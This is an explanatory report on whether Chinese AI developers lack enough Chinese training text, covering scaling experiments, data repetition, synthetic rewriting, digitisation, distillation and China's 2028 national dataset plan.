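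The collection held 125 billion tokens of Chinese, enough that the Chinese-only model never had to repeat any, so the test didn't measure the effects of scarcity. It is not very surprising that a small model with plenty of fresh Chinese text learns Chinese better without English. The result may not apply to a developer who has run out of Chinese text.

Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) tested that situation with Arabic in *Mix, Don't Tune*. They gave each model only 200 million tokens of Arabic, repeated up to 100 times, and compared training on Arabic alone with training on Arabic plus fresh English text. They also worked out how much distinct Arabic text an Arabic-only model would need to match the bilingual one.

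Adding English didn't help the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, because 200 million Arabic tokens were enough. For the largest, with 1.43 billion parameters, adding English helped as much as having 3.2 times as much Arabic text, measured by loss. Measured by school science questions in Arabic, it helped as much as having 8.1 times as much, or 13.4 times with further tuning. The best score rose from about 34% to 41%, where guessing gets 25%. The mix with the lowest loss was a tenth Arabic.

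The benefit was larger on the science questions, probably because they depend on facts that the English text contains and the 200 million tokens of Arabic don't. Loss mostly reflects how well the model predicts Arabic wording, which English text helps less with.

So English text seems to help when a language has too little text for the size of the model. The 3 trillion tokens of Chinese are 15,000 times as much text as the Arabic in this experiment. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also about a thousand times larger than Jeha's largest model, and larger models need more text.

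Another *ATLAS* experiment gives a rough idea of how much text is enough. Longpre and colleagues took a model already trained on hundreds of languages, trained it further in one of them, and compared it with a new model trained only on that language. The multilingual model started ahead, but at 2 billion parameters the new model caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Their fitted rule implies that a new model with 50 billion parameters, far larger than any they tested, would need 1.2 to 2.3 trillion tokens to catch up, which is still less than the estimated stock of good Chinese text.

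Extra Chinese text also brings diminishing returns. For models trained only on Chinese, the fitted formula is approximately:

loss = 1.08 + 3,640/*N*⁰·⁴⁶ + 31,900/*D*⁰·⁴⁶

Doubling the text from 125 to 250 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.068, while doubling it from 4 to 8 trillion lowers it by 0.014, about a fifth as much. The second figure is again an extrapolation. The additional 4 trillion tokens could still be useful, because a fact that appears on three web pages barely changes the average loss, however useful it is to someone who asks about it.

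Languages seem to help one another on average when the model is large enough. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) estimate in *ATLAS*, a summary on Google's research blog, that a developer who doubles the number of languages needs a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total (17% less per language) to keep the same quality in each.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Models' coding ability carries over to Chinese fairly well. In *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 50 software bugs to fix, with the instructions in English and then in a professional Chinese translation.

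| Model | Developer's country | Solved in English | Solved in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | China | 66.0% | 61.5% |
| GLM-5 | China | 64.6% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | United States | 36.0% | 26.1% |

All three models did worse in Chinese, including the two Chinese ones, but they kept most of their ability. With so few tasks, a difference of ten points is about one standard error, so the decline could be due to chance. It could also be larger than it looks, because Ren and colleagues excluded 11 of MiniMax's Chinese attempts for technical errors. If those count as failures, its Chinese score is 48%. The programs came from popular open-source projects, whose code and documentation are mostly in English. That would favour English instructions whatever the model had trained on.

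Mathematics should carry over at least as well as code, because equations look the same in both languages. The Arabic experiment suggests that school science also carries over.

A model can't learn facts from English text if nobody has written about them in English. It may learn from English how a contract works, but not how a court in Henan usually treats unpaid wages. English websites explain famous Chinese idioms, but probably not last month's slang. Dialects are harder because even Chinese sources contain little dialect text. Mandarin is likely to help more than English with dialects, since Longpre and colleagues found the strongest transfer between languages that share a script or a family.

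Models also need Classical Chinese texts to learn Classical Chinese. *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch* (2025) describes a model trained on old poetry, prose and novels as well as modern news, encyclopedias and forums. Its developers wanted both because people ask about ancient texts in modern Chinese and expect answers they can understand. Training on English translations of the best-known classics wouldn't teach a model to punctuate lesser-known works in the original, such as an obscure county history.

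DeepSeek seems to agree that such knowledge requires more text. For V4 it built a larger multilingual corpus to capture "long-tail knowledge across different cultures", meaning the many facts that few documents mention.

### How models do on tests in Chinese

C-Eval, the most familiar Chinese test, is now too easy to show much about the effect of having less Chinese text. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.1% on it, according to *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?* (2025). V4-Pro reached 93.1% with more than twice the training data. Many of the exam questions also come from subjects like physics and medicine, which a model can learn from English.

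Short questions about Chinese facts are a better test. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it published results on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of such questions, and on SimpleQA, the English test that inspired it. V3 scored 64.8% on the Chinese test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 59.3%, but 24.9% on the English test, where GPT-4o scored 38.2%. If a shortage of Chinese text had been holding DeepSeek back, V3 should have trailed GPT-4o in Chinese rather than in English.

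Llama 3.1 scored 50.4% on the same Chinese test, slightly higher than Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which scored 48.4%. Llama was trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens of text in languages other than English, and only part of that was Chinese. But the Llama model had 405 billion parameters, while the Qwen model had 72 billion. Larger models retain more rare facts, so Llama's size may have made up for its lack of Chinese text.

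These models are two years old, and their successors score differently. The results still show that a developer can build a model with a reasonable knowledge of China from much less Chinese text than Chinese companies have. But even V3 got more than a third of the Chinese questions wrong, and more Chinese text might well help with those.

### Do Chinese developers pay more per useful token?

The Next Web says they do, but whether that is true depends on which cost it means.

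Computing costs depend partly on how many tokens a passage contains. Researchers compare languages with a parity ratio, which is the number of tokens a tokenizer produces for a set of sentences in one language divided by the number it produces for the same sentences in English. At equal prices per token, a ratio of 2 means the text costs twice as much to process as the English version. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports ratios for Hindi of 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 2.81 with DeepSeek-V3's.

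Chinese does much better, with a median ratio of 1.28 and a range of 0.93 to 4.99 across the 14 tokenizers in *TokSuite* (2025). Chinese developers can choose a tokenizer with a ratio near the low end of that range or design their own. CGTN reported that Qwen and DeepSeek use fewer tokens for Chinese than for English.

A low ratio can be misleading because it may result from a tokenizer handling English badly. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* found that DeepSeek V3's tokenizer needs only 1% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's, so poor handling of English doesn't explain its low ratio. Training on a given passage therefore takes no more computation in Chinese than in English, at least for DeepSeek.

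People who use American models in Chinese tend to pay more, which may be the source of the claim. In the coding test, the Chinese runs used 1.28 times as many prompt tokens as the English ones on MiniMax-2.7, 1.09 times as many on GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.98 times as many on GLM-5. These runs included a lot of program code, so the ratios don't compare translations of a single passage. After adjusting for success rates, the cost per solved bug was 37%, 50% and 15% higher in Chinese, respectively. These figures are costs to customers and don't measure the price of training data.

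Finding good text is a separate expense, and it may well be higher for Chinese because of the labelling costs described earlier and perhaps because filters reject more Chinese text. But filtering takes very little computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters at a time, needs about 290 billion operations per token. A filter with 100 million parameters needs about 0.2 billion to score a token. If it keeps 17.5% of the text, as the OpenCSG team's did, it scores nearly six tokens for each one it keeps. That adds 0.4% to the computation needed to train on the token, and a filter that kept only half as much text would add 0.8%. Paying experts and publishers is the expensive part, and a developer can use what it buys for several models.

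The claim makes most sense for developers who have to repeat Chinese text. The model learns less from each repetition, so each useful token takes more computing power. How much more depends on how often developers repeat the text and what they mix with it.

### Missing text or missing chips?

The idea that a lack of data explains part of China's gap with the United States is older than the August story. Wang and Zhi noted in 2024 that American organisations had released 109 foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2023, compared with 20 from China. They reported that people in the industry attributed the gap to algorithms and chips, as well as a lack of training data. Neither they nor The Next Web tried to measure how much each factor contributed.

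Computing power has a broader effect than Chinese text because a shortage of it makes a model worse in every language. A training run takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. A developer with fewer chips therefore has to train a smaller model, use less text or take longer. It also has to run fewer experiments, which slows work on algorithms.

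China isn't short of computing power in total. Its capacity for AI computing reached 780,000 petaflops in 2025, the second largest in the world, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). By the formula above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run took about 10²⁵ operations. All of China's AI computing capacity, running at its theoretical peak, could do that in under four hours.

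No developer can use all of the country's chips, though, because they belong to many owners and a large run needs thousands of suitable chips connected to one another. The computing used in the final run also excludes earlier experiments and later stages of training. The number of good chips one developer can get is what matters, and there is direct evidence that they are short. The new American rule on overseas data centres could delay Zhipu's next model into 2027. The Next Web doesn't name a developer that has delayed a model because it lacked Chinese text.

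If missing Chinese text were the main problem, Chinese models would lag most on questions about China and least on mathematics, code and English facts. If computing power were the main problem, they would lag broadly, perhaps least on questions about China, where they have more relevant text. The SimpleQA results fit the second pattern, but less experience or weaker algorithms could also produce it.

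A shortage of English text could also contribute to the gap between Chinese and American models, even if a shortage of Chinese text does not. American companies have a clearer right to scan books they have bought, and some have licences from Western publishers. If so, more Chinese websites would do little to close the gap.

A controlled experiment would give better evidence. A developer could train two identical models with the same computing power, one on repeated Chinese text and the other with new Chinese text replacing the repeats. A third model could be trained on the first model's text with twice the computing power. A less expensive test would compare companies. Tencent and ByteDance own platforms full of Chinese writing that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI can't use. If Tencent's and ByteDance's models answered questions about Chinese slang, local facts and recent events more accurately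 than rival models trained with similar computing power, that would be good evidence that the missing text matters. The companies would have to disclose whether they train on their users' posts and how much computing power they use.

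## How do developers make up for missing text?

Developers can increase the amount of training text more easily than they can add new facts to it. Training on the same pages several times, or having a model rewrite them, adds trillions of usable tokens but almost no new facts. Developers can add new facts by scanning old books and paying experts to write, but these methods produce much less text.

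### Reading the same text again

A developer with one trillion tokens of Chinese text can train on them four times instead of finding three trillion more. Researchers call each pass an epoch. Later epochs still help because each training step adjusts the model only slightly, so it doesn't learn everything it could from a page the first time.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how quickly the benefit fades. They summarised the results in a formula:

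*D′* = *U* + *U* × *K* × (1 − exp(−*R*/*K*))

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of extra passes after the first, and *D′* is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. *K* is a constant, estimated at about 15, and exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*. While *R* is small compared with *K*, a repeated token is almost as useful as a new one. As *R* grows, *D′* approaches *U* × (1 + *K*), so repeating a text can't make it more useful than fresh text about 16 times as long.

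For one trillion tokens and four passes, *R* is 3 and exp(−3/15) is 0.819. That gives 1 + 15 × 0.181, or 3.7 trillion.

| Passes over 1 trillion tokens | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |

The experiments support the top of the table well. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens.

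The bottom of the table is too optimistic, because under this formula more repetition can never make a model worse. Some of Muennighoff's models did get worse, including ones that made 44 passes, though the team expected better training settings to prevent this. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same problem in models with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. These models were overfitting, which means they had begun to memorise particular sentences at the expense of patterns that apply to other text.

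Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added overfitting to the calculation. They count repeated tokens as if they were new and add a penalty to the loss. The simplest version of the penalty is *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a constant. The penalty doubles if the model doubles in size or if the amount of distinct text halves.

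They then tested the two formulas by training the model that each one recommended for 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing power. The 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, and theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model was clearly better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

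In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a token read a second time is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)⁰·²⁴ passes, where *D* is the total number of tokens the model reads, including repeats, and *N* is its number of parameters. That is four or five passes for a model trained on few tokens per parameter and ten for one trained on many. When they trained every model on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

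For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model with more than a trillion parameters, the rule gives about 13 passes based on only the parameters it uses for each token, or about six based on all of them. Both numbers are huge extrapolations, since the models behind the rule had at most 361 million parameters. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), whose largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, also warns that the results may well change for models that, like DeepSeek's, use only some of their parameters for each token.

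Still, training on the same text four times seems safe by either count. The estimated 3 to 7 trillion tokens of good Chinese text on the open web would then be as useful as 11 to 26 trillion tokens of new text. That is probably as much Chinese as any developer wants in a training run of 30-odd trillion tokens. A small team with a few billion tokens on a specialised subject will run into overfitting sooner, because it has much less text per parameter.

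Developers can also train on repeated text more effectively. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting penalty by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero, which makes memorising harder. Chai and Xiong found that spreading the repeats across all of training works better than replaying one portion of the data several times in a row.

Code can replace some of the missing prose. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python programs into their training text and found that this could double the effective amount of data, even for models tested only on ordinary language. A more radical option is to train a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Each pass can hide different tokens, so the same page gives the model a new exercise. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained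 Settings* (2025) argues for using these models when text is scarce, but the leading Chinese models still predict the next token.

### Rewriting text

Synthetic data is training data that a model or simulation produces. The most conservative method is to have a model reword real pages. The new model is then trained on the same facts in several wordings, which makes it harder for it to memorise any one wording.

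*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a simple version:

1. Ask a model to rewrite each web document in the style of a Wikipedia article.
2. Repeat this several times for each document. The rewrites differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. Mix the rewrites with the original documents in a chosen proportion, and train on both.

The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, so they must have lost some detail, which is one good reason to keep the originals.

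While developing Kimi K2, Moonshot AI compared rewriting with repetition by training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text and testing it on the English SimpleQA questions. The model got 23.8% of the questions right after training on the original text ten times, 27.4% after training on one rewrite ten times, and 28.9% after training on ten different rewrites once each. This is good evidence that varied wording helps a model learn facts, although Moonshot rewrote each large collection at most twice for the final training run. The company also listed factual accuracy among the unsolved problems.

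Rewriting text to make synthetic training data took 27% of the total computing power for a model with 400 million parameters and 19% for one with 1.1 billion, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. The resulting models beat those trained by simply repeating the original text, and they kept their lead after further training on instructions. This share should keep falling for larger models, since a fairly small model can do the rewriting.

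*BeyondWeb* (2025) tested several families of rewriting models and found that a better rewriter did not reliably produce better training data. A Chinese developer therefore shouldn't need access to the best American model to rewrite text. Training on the BeyondWeb data raised scores by 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on model size, compared with training on Nemotron-Synth, another synthetic dataset. This shows that the rewriting method matters, but it provides little evidence about how rewritten text compares with new human writing.

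### Translation and generated textbooks

Translating English into Chinese looks like an obvious solution, given how much more English there is on the web. It would also be cheap. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read or write a token, so a translator with 10 billion parameters would need around 4 × 10²² operations to turn a trillion English tokens into roughly as many Chinese ones. That is 0.4% of the computation in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run. (The real cost would be higher, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training.)

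The benefit of translating text into Chinese is harder to estimate, because a large model already transfers much of what it learns in English to Chinese. Translation should help most where that transfer is weak, such as in learning the usual Chinese names for technical terms. Moonshot did the reverse for Kimi K2, translating mathematical material from other languages into English.

Translated text also tends to follow English sentence patterns, and it describes American courts, schools and hospitals. Huanqiu quotes Zhao Yanjun of iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company, on 上火 ("internal heat") and 湿气 ("dampness"), terms from traditional Chinese medicine that a model can interpret properly only in a Chinese context. Translated American medical advice will not explain how a patient in Guangzhou uses these words.

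Developers also have models write material from scratch, usually textbooks, exercises and worked solutions. Alibaba reported that its older models generated trillions of tokens for Qwen3, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Smaller groups can download such material, for example the synthetic textbooks in Yu and colleagues' OpenCSG corpus. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with a separate part for step-by-step reasoning.

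The main part of CCI4.0 also shows how much developers rely on English, even when they have a lot of Chinese text. The dataset, compiled by a Chinese institute, has 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web text in this part and 22.5 terabytes of English, about four times as much. If the files contain only text, the Chinese portion would come to about 1.1 trillion tokens at 4.8 bytes per token, more than twice as much as OpenCSG's larger dataset.

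Generated text also loses rare material, which is a more serious weakness. Suppose a Hakka expression appears on one web page in a million, and a model generates a million new pages, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of containing it. There is a 37% chance that the expression appears on none of them. In that case, a model trained only on those pages won't learn it. Real models lose more, because they favour common wordings. Researchers call this loss model collapse when it builds up over several generations of models.

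Keeping real text in the training data largely prevents model collapse, in which models trained on generated text lose rare knowledge. Rewriting is safer than generating text from scratch because every rewrite starts from a real page. But a gain in average test scores, like BeyondWeb's, wouldn't show whether rare knowledge had been lost. For Chinese, the danger is greatest where text is already scarce, such as in dialects and local history.

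### Scanning books and recording speech

Digitising, which Sun Maosong and Kong Cunliang recommend, differs from the other methods by adding text that no model has seen. Zhao (2025) reports in *Guideline to develop AI-backed Chinese language database* that China's education ministry, language commission and internet regulator issued joint guidance on speeding up the digitisation of ancient texts and building a national corpus.

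A scan is a picture, so a program has to turn it into characters, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). The program finds the columns of text, works out their order, separates the characters, and compares each one with the shapes it learned in training. This is easy for a modern printed novel but harder for an old woodblock edition, which has columns that run from right to left, commentary squeezed into half-width double columns, worn or broken strokes, and characters in forms that nobody uses any more. Most of these old books also have little or no punctuation, so another program or an editor has to add it.

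Xinmin Evening News's *穿越时光 让AI读懂古文字* (2026) shows one specialised system, TongGu OCR, reading part of a handwritten temple record from Hangzhou. The example demonstrates that the system can handle calligraphy, but measuring its error rate would require testing it on thousands of pages.

Small differences in accuracy matter. At 98% accuracy, a scanned book of 200,000 characters contains 4,000 mistakes, and about one 15-character sentence in four has at least one. At 99.5%, the book contains 1,000 mistakes, and about one sentence in fourteen has at least one. A language model can repair many of these from context, but it may also replace a rare, correct character with a common one. Its corrections need checking because names and obscure words are much of the reason for scanning an old book.

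Classical texts would add very few tokens. The *Siku Quanshu*, an 18th-century imperial library, has about 800 million characters. Even at one token per character, that is less than 0.03% of 3 trillion tokens. Dialect recordings wouldn't add much either. A person speaking 240 characters a minute produces about 9,000 tokens an hour, so 100,000 hours of interviews would yield less than a billion tokens. Transcribing them would also be slow, since many dialect words have no agreed written form.

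Modern documents are a much richer source. For Qwen3, Alibaba used one of its image-reading models to extract text from large numbers of PDF-like files, then cleaned it up with a language model and obtained trillions of tokens. Alibaba didn't say how many were Chinese. Many of these files were presumably digital already, so the work was more about reading files that ordinary web crawlers handle badly than about scanning paper.

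The AoCang science corpus, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched in July, belongs in this category too. Mo and Li (2026), in *China unveils AI corpus to push advanced tech research*, give its size as 150 million research papers, 120 million patents and more than 320 petabytes of scientific data. The scientific data can't be mostly text, because 320 petabytes is over a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole indexed web. At an assumed 7,000 tokens each, the papers would hold about a trillion tokens, as much as one estimate for all the academic articles in the world. So either a large part of the collection is foreign, or many entries are only abstracts. AoCang's operators are building it into Doubao, Qwen and a medical system from Ant Group, which should help those models more with science than with Chinese.

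### Paying people

A company can also pay people to produce the text it lacks. In 2024 the consultancy Sinolytics wrote that ByteDance was reportedly paying people to hold conversations based on prepared prompts. Baidu had opened data-processing centres in small cities, where wages are lower.

More of the money now goes to experts. A lawyer might write a sample answer to a legal question, mark errors in the AI's answer, or rank several answers. Pierson and Wang report that American data suppliers such as Mercor and Scale AI recruit mathematicians to annotate proofs and lawyers to mark up briefs. They add that China's plan also calls for a move from cheap manual labelling to this kind of work.

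Paid writers could not produce an entire pretraining corpus. If a company hired 10,000 people for 2,000 hours a year, and each produced 1,000 usable characters an hour, it would have 12.5 billion tokens after a year, or 0.4% of a 3-trillion-token corpus. At a hypothetical $5 an hour, that would cost $100 million.

In post-training, by contrast, even a few good examples help a lot. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training a model many times on a small set of long worked solutions with training it once on a larger set, for the same total amount of training. Repeating the small set gave better results. This suggests that a Chinese company could improve a model substantially with a few hundred excellent solutions, although so few can't cover much of the law or medicine.

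Developers can get more text for the effort by buying or borrowing existing archives, if the owners agree. Taiwan's digital ministry opened a licensed corpus in late 2025, at first mainly with government documents, and by the end of August 2026 it held about 2.2 billion tokens, according to 聯合新聞網's *主權AI拚在地化 數發部啟動民間語料徵集、22億 Tokens 再擴充*. That is about 18,000 books' worth of text, and about half a percent of OpenCSG's larger dataset. The ministry has since asked publishers and e-book platforms to contribute works without payment, with a right to withdraw them later. Mainland China has many more publishers, but a corpus that depends on individual permission will probably grow slowly there too.

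### Learning from another model

In the fullest form of distillation, the model in training (the student) trains on the probabilities that the stronger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. A web page provides only one continuation of 我喜欢, such as 喝茶. The teacher might give 喝茶 20%, 看书 ("read books") 10%, and so on through the whole list, so the student gets far more information from the same few characters. In a simpler form, the student trains on the teacher's written answers as ordinary text.

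Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones without objection, but Chinese companies' distillation of American models is disputed. American companies such as Anthropic complain that it amounts to copying their technology, as Pierson and Wang report. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. The Tom's Hardware article suggests that such measures, if they work, could help widen the gap between Chinese and Western models from between three and six months to about nine months.

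Xiaomeng Lu thinks Chinese labs distil partly because they lack useful data. This is plausible for expert answers and step-by-step reasoning, which are expensive to buy from people but cheap to generate with a strong teacher model. But distillation is a poor substitute for missing Chinese text, because a teacher model can't supply information it lacks. American developers have no special supply of Chinese local history or courtroom practice, and GPT-4o already trailed DeepSeek-V3 on Chinese facts in 2024. If Chinese companies distil American models, they probably do it for skills that have little to do with the Chinese language. Saving time and computing power may be a bigger reason than poor access to data.

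### Tasks instead of text

Reinforcement learning, an increasingly important part of post-training, needs much less human writing because the model learns from text it generates itself. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation or code that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

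In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had applied reinforcement learning to its pretrained V3 model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This kind of training is limited by the supply of problems that are difficult enough and have reliable answers. The language of the problems hardly matters, and developers can translate them if it does.

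The method works less well where a program can't check the answer. A program can test whether code sorts a list correctly, but not whether a paragraph sounds natural to a reader in Chengdu or whether a summary of a county's history is fair. A developer could train a model on 10,000 questions about wage disputes in Henan with correct answers attached, but it would again have to pay lawyers to write them, and the lawyers would need access to the court judgments.

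## What does China's 2028 dataset plan do?

The plan encourages companies, hospitals and government departments to turn records they already hold into training data, and it encourages AI developers to pay for that data. Its goals for 2028 contain no numbers. The plan also seems to leave out the kind of text the August story was about, such as ordinary web pages and encyclopedias.

### How the plan came about

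In 2020 China listed data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, according to Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026). Classifying data this way implies that it should have owners, prices and a market. Part of the job of the National Data Administration (NDA), which the government set up in October 2023, is to build the basic systems these require.

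An early programme was the National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, which covers 2024 to 2026. It aims to break down bureaucratic barriers to the flow of data in industries such as farming, transport and health care, and to train models for each sector on that data. By June 2026 the NDA had identified 760 typical uses of data in 11 industries, against a target of 300. This is weak evidence of success, because the agency decides what counts as a typical use.

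AI Plus is a national campaign to bring AI into every part of the economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy document on it in 2025, and Shanghai's data bureau cited that document when it invited proposals for dataset projects (上海市数据局, 2025). Xinhua's *China explores, develops better datasets for smarter digital future* (2026) reports that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for the full rollout of AI Plus. To use AI in its own work, an industry needs data about that work, and the dataset plan is meant to provide it.

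The NDA published a draft of the plan on 15 April 2026 and gave the public a week to comment. It adopted the final version on 3 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, and published it on 8 June. CSET has translated the full draft but was still translating the final version in July. The passages of the final text that Chinese media printed follow the draft closely, and the official summary lists the same six actions. The draft is therefore a good guide to most of the plan, but not to copyright, because the final version probably dropped the draft's promise on fair use.

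### The six actions

The table follows CSET's translation of the draft. The last column lists those whom the draft names.

| Action | Main measures | Who is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen foundations and expand capacity | List the data each industry has and needs, and build datasets | The leading companies in each supply chain |
| Tackle labelling | Replace cheap manual labelling with work by experts and software | Seven pilot cities, colleges, labelling companies |
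| Improve quality | Write standards, and test datasets in a way that every region accepts | Industries and local governments |
| Support applications | Show datasets at work, and bring suppliers and users together | Companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations |
| Manage datasets | Build a national platform, and work out rules on data rights and ethics | Local governments and industries, with their own sections of the platform |
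| Create value | Sell datasets, borrow against them and insure them | Government departments, state-owned enterprises and AI developers, as early buyers |

Suppose a power company photographs its boilers. Engineers mark the cracks, and a testing body checks their work. The company trains a model to find cracks, then lists the dataset on the national platform and sells it to other power companies. When the model misses a crack, an engineer corrects the error, and the correction becomes new training data. The NDA calls this kind of loop a "data flywheel".

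Most of the measures are things to "encourage", "support" or "explore". The clearest duties, at the end of the draft, are for the NDA to coordinate the work and for local governments to organise it in their areas and arrange money for buying data. The draft also encourages local governments to set up special funds, but gives no amounts. One useful measure would protect people from liability if a project fails even though they acted with due care, which would ease officials' fear of blame.

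*国家数据局：到2028年底 建成一批覆盖重点领域、经过应用验证的行业高质量数据集* (2026), a report in the financial newspaper 第一财经, lists the goals in the plan's final version for the end of 2028. By then, China should have "a number of" industry datasets proven in use, along with model applications, strong data companies, trained specialists, tools and standards. "A number of" could mean two good datasets in each field or two hundred, so it will be hard to show that the plan has failed.

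A numerical target might have been worse, however, because officials could meet a quota by splitting one dataset into ten. Requiring evidence that a dataset is useful in practice is more demanding, if someone enforces it.

Local governments are also setting their own targets. On 2 December 2026, Beijing's city government published a plan to build 200 datasets in advanced industries by 2028, which should serve 100 industry models and AI agents, according to 聯合新聞網's *北京力爭 建200個高精尖數據集*.

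### What counts as a high-quality dataset?

In August 2025, a national standards committee issued an official definition of "high-quality dataset". The term means a collection of gathered and processed data that developers can use directly to build and train AI models and that improves a model's performance, according to Samantha Hoffman (2026) in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

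The standards judge quality on five points: large scale, robust security, "correct" viewpoint, good results and wide application. A separate compliance rule excludes content that violates socialist core values, discriminates, breaks commercial law or infringes other people's rights. The viewpoint criterion is unlikely to affect a dataset of factory motor vibrations, but under it accurate, well-edited history lessons could be rated low in quality for political reasons.

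The requirement that a dataset improve model performance is hard to apply because the improvement depends on the model as much as on the data. A collection of tax rulings might help a small model a great deal and add nothing to a large one that has already learned them. The draft plan therefore calls for testing a dataset in two steps, first by inspecting the data and then by checking how models perform with it. If the testers are independent, the results could also help buyers judge a dataset before they pay for it.

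The China Academy of Industrial Internet (2025), a state research institute, complained in *工业高质量数据集研究报告* that the concept of a high-quality industrial dataset was unclear and that the standards for grading and classifying such datasets were incomplete. The report came out in September 2025, just after the new standards.

The standards also divide datasets into three classes. The table adds an example of each for diabetes.

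| Class | Usual sources | Sensitivity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Encyclopedias and internet platforms | Low | An encyclopedia article on diabetes |
| Industry general knowledge | Academic papers, industry reports, official documents | Low | Published research on insulin doses |
| Industry specialist knowledge | An organisation's internal systems | High | A hospital's records of its diabetic patients |

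The plan appears to cover only the two industry classes. The draft defines its subject as those two and leaves out general knowledge. Shanghai called for projects in the same two classes, and etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service, reports that the NDA and the industry ministry did the same in a joint programme in April 2026. The final plan keeps "industry" in its title and organises the work by sector. Ordinary Chinese web text, online encyclopedias and most novels therefore fall outside it.

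The plan covers some Chinese prose. Its industry general class includes journals, and its sectors include education, culture and scientific research. So the plan could produce some of the scholarly text that Sun Maosong and Kong Cunliang find missing from Chinese corpora, though it doesn't cover the encyclopedias on their list.

### What kinds of data developers want

第一财经 reports that the final text lists eight types of data: text, code, images, audio, video, point clouds (three-dimensional measurements, often from laser scanners), readings taken over time, and scientific data. The text also calls for data on how robots touch, move and navigate, and for datasets to train world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change.

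Beijing's city government publishes lists of datasets that organisations want, which show demand better than a national plan can. The first entries in the June list, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单*, include first-person video of workers' hands handling objects, three-dimensional engineering drawings, and force readings from robot grippers. One entry requires labels to be 99% accurate and faces to be blurred. The March list includes a request for readings from robot hands at 30 frames a second or more, with the sensors' clocks no more than 16 milliseconds apart. When these entries include language, it mostly describes a task or an object, so a robot dataset of many terabytes might contain only a few pages of Chinese.

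Language models could be trained on billions of pages that people had written for other reasons, but no similar archive existed of the touch readings from a robot's fingers as it folds a shirt. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told a summit in April 2026 that existing AI already works well where there is enough good data, but that humanoid robots lack such data. Unitree has released a dataset of whole-body movements for anyone to use. NDA head Liu Liehong also linked the coming plan to robots in a speech on 31 May, according to Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026).

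### How much of the data can be text?

The official count of high-quality datasets has grown quickly. The June 2025 figures come from Hoffman, the March 2026 figures from Xinhua's Korean service, the June 2026 figures from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), and the August 2026 figures from IT之家's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026). A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes.

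| Date | Datasets | Total size (petabytes) | Average size (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 116,000 | 960 | 8 |
| June 2026 | about 120,000 | 1,565 | 13 |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 | 14 |

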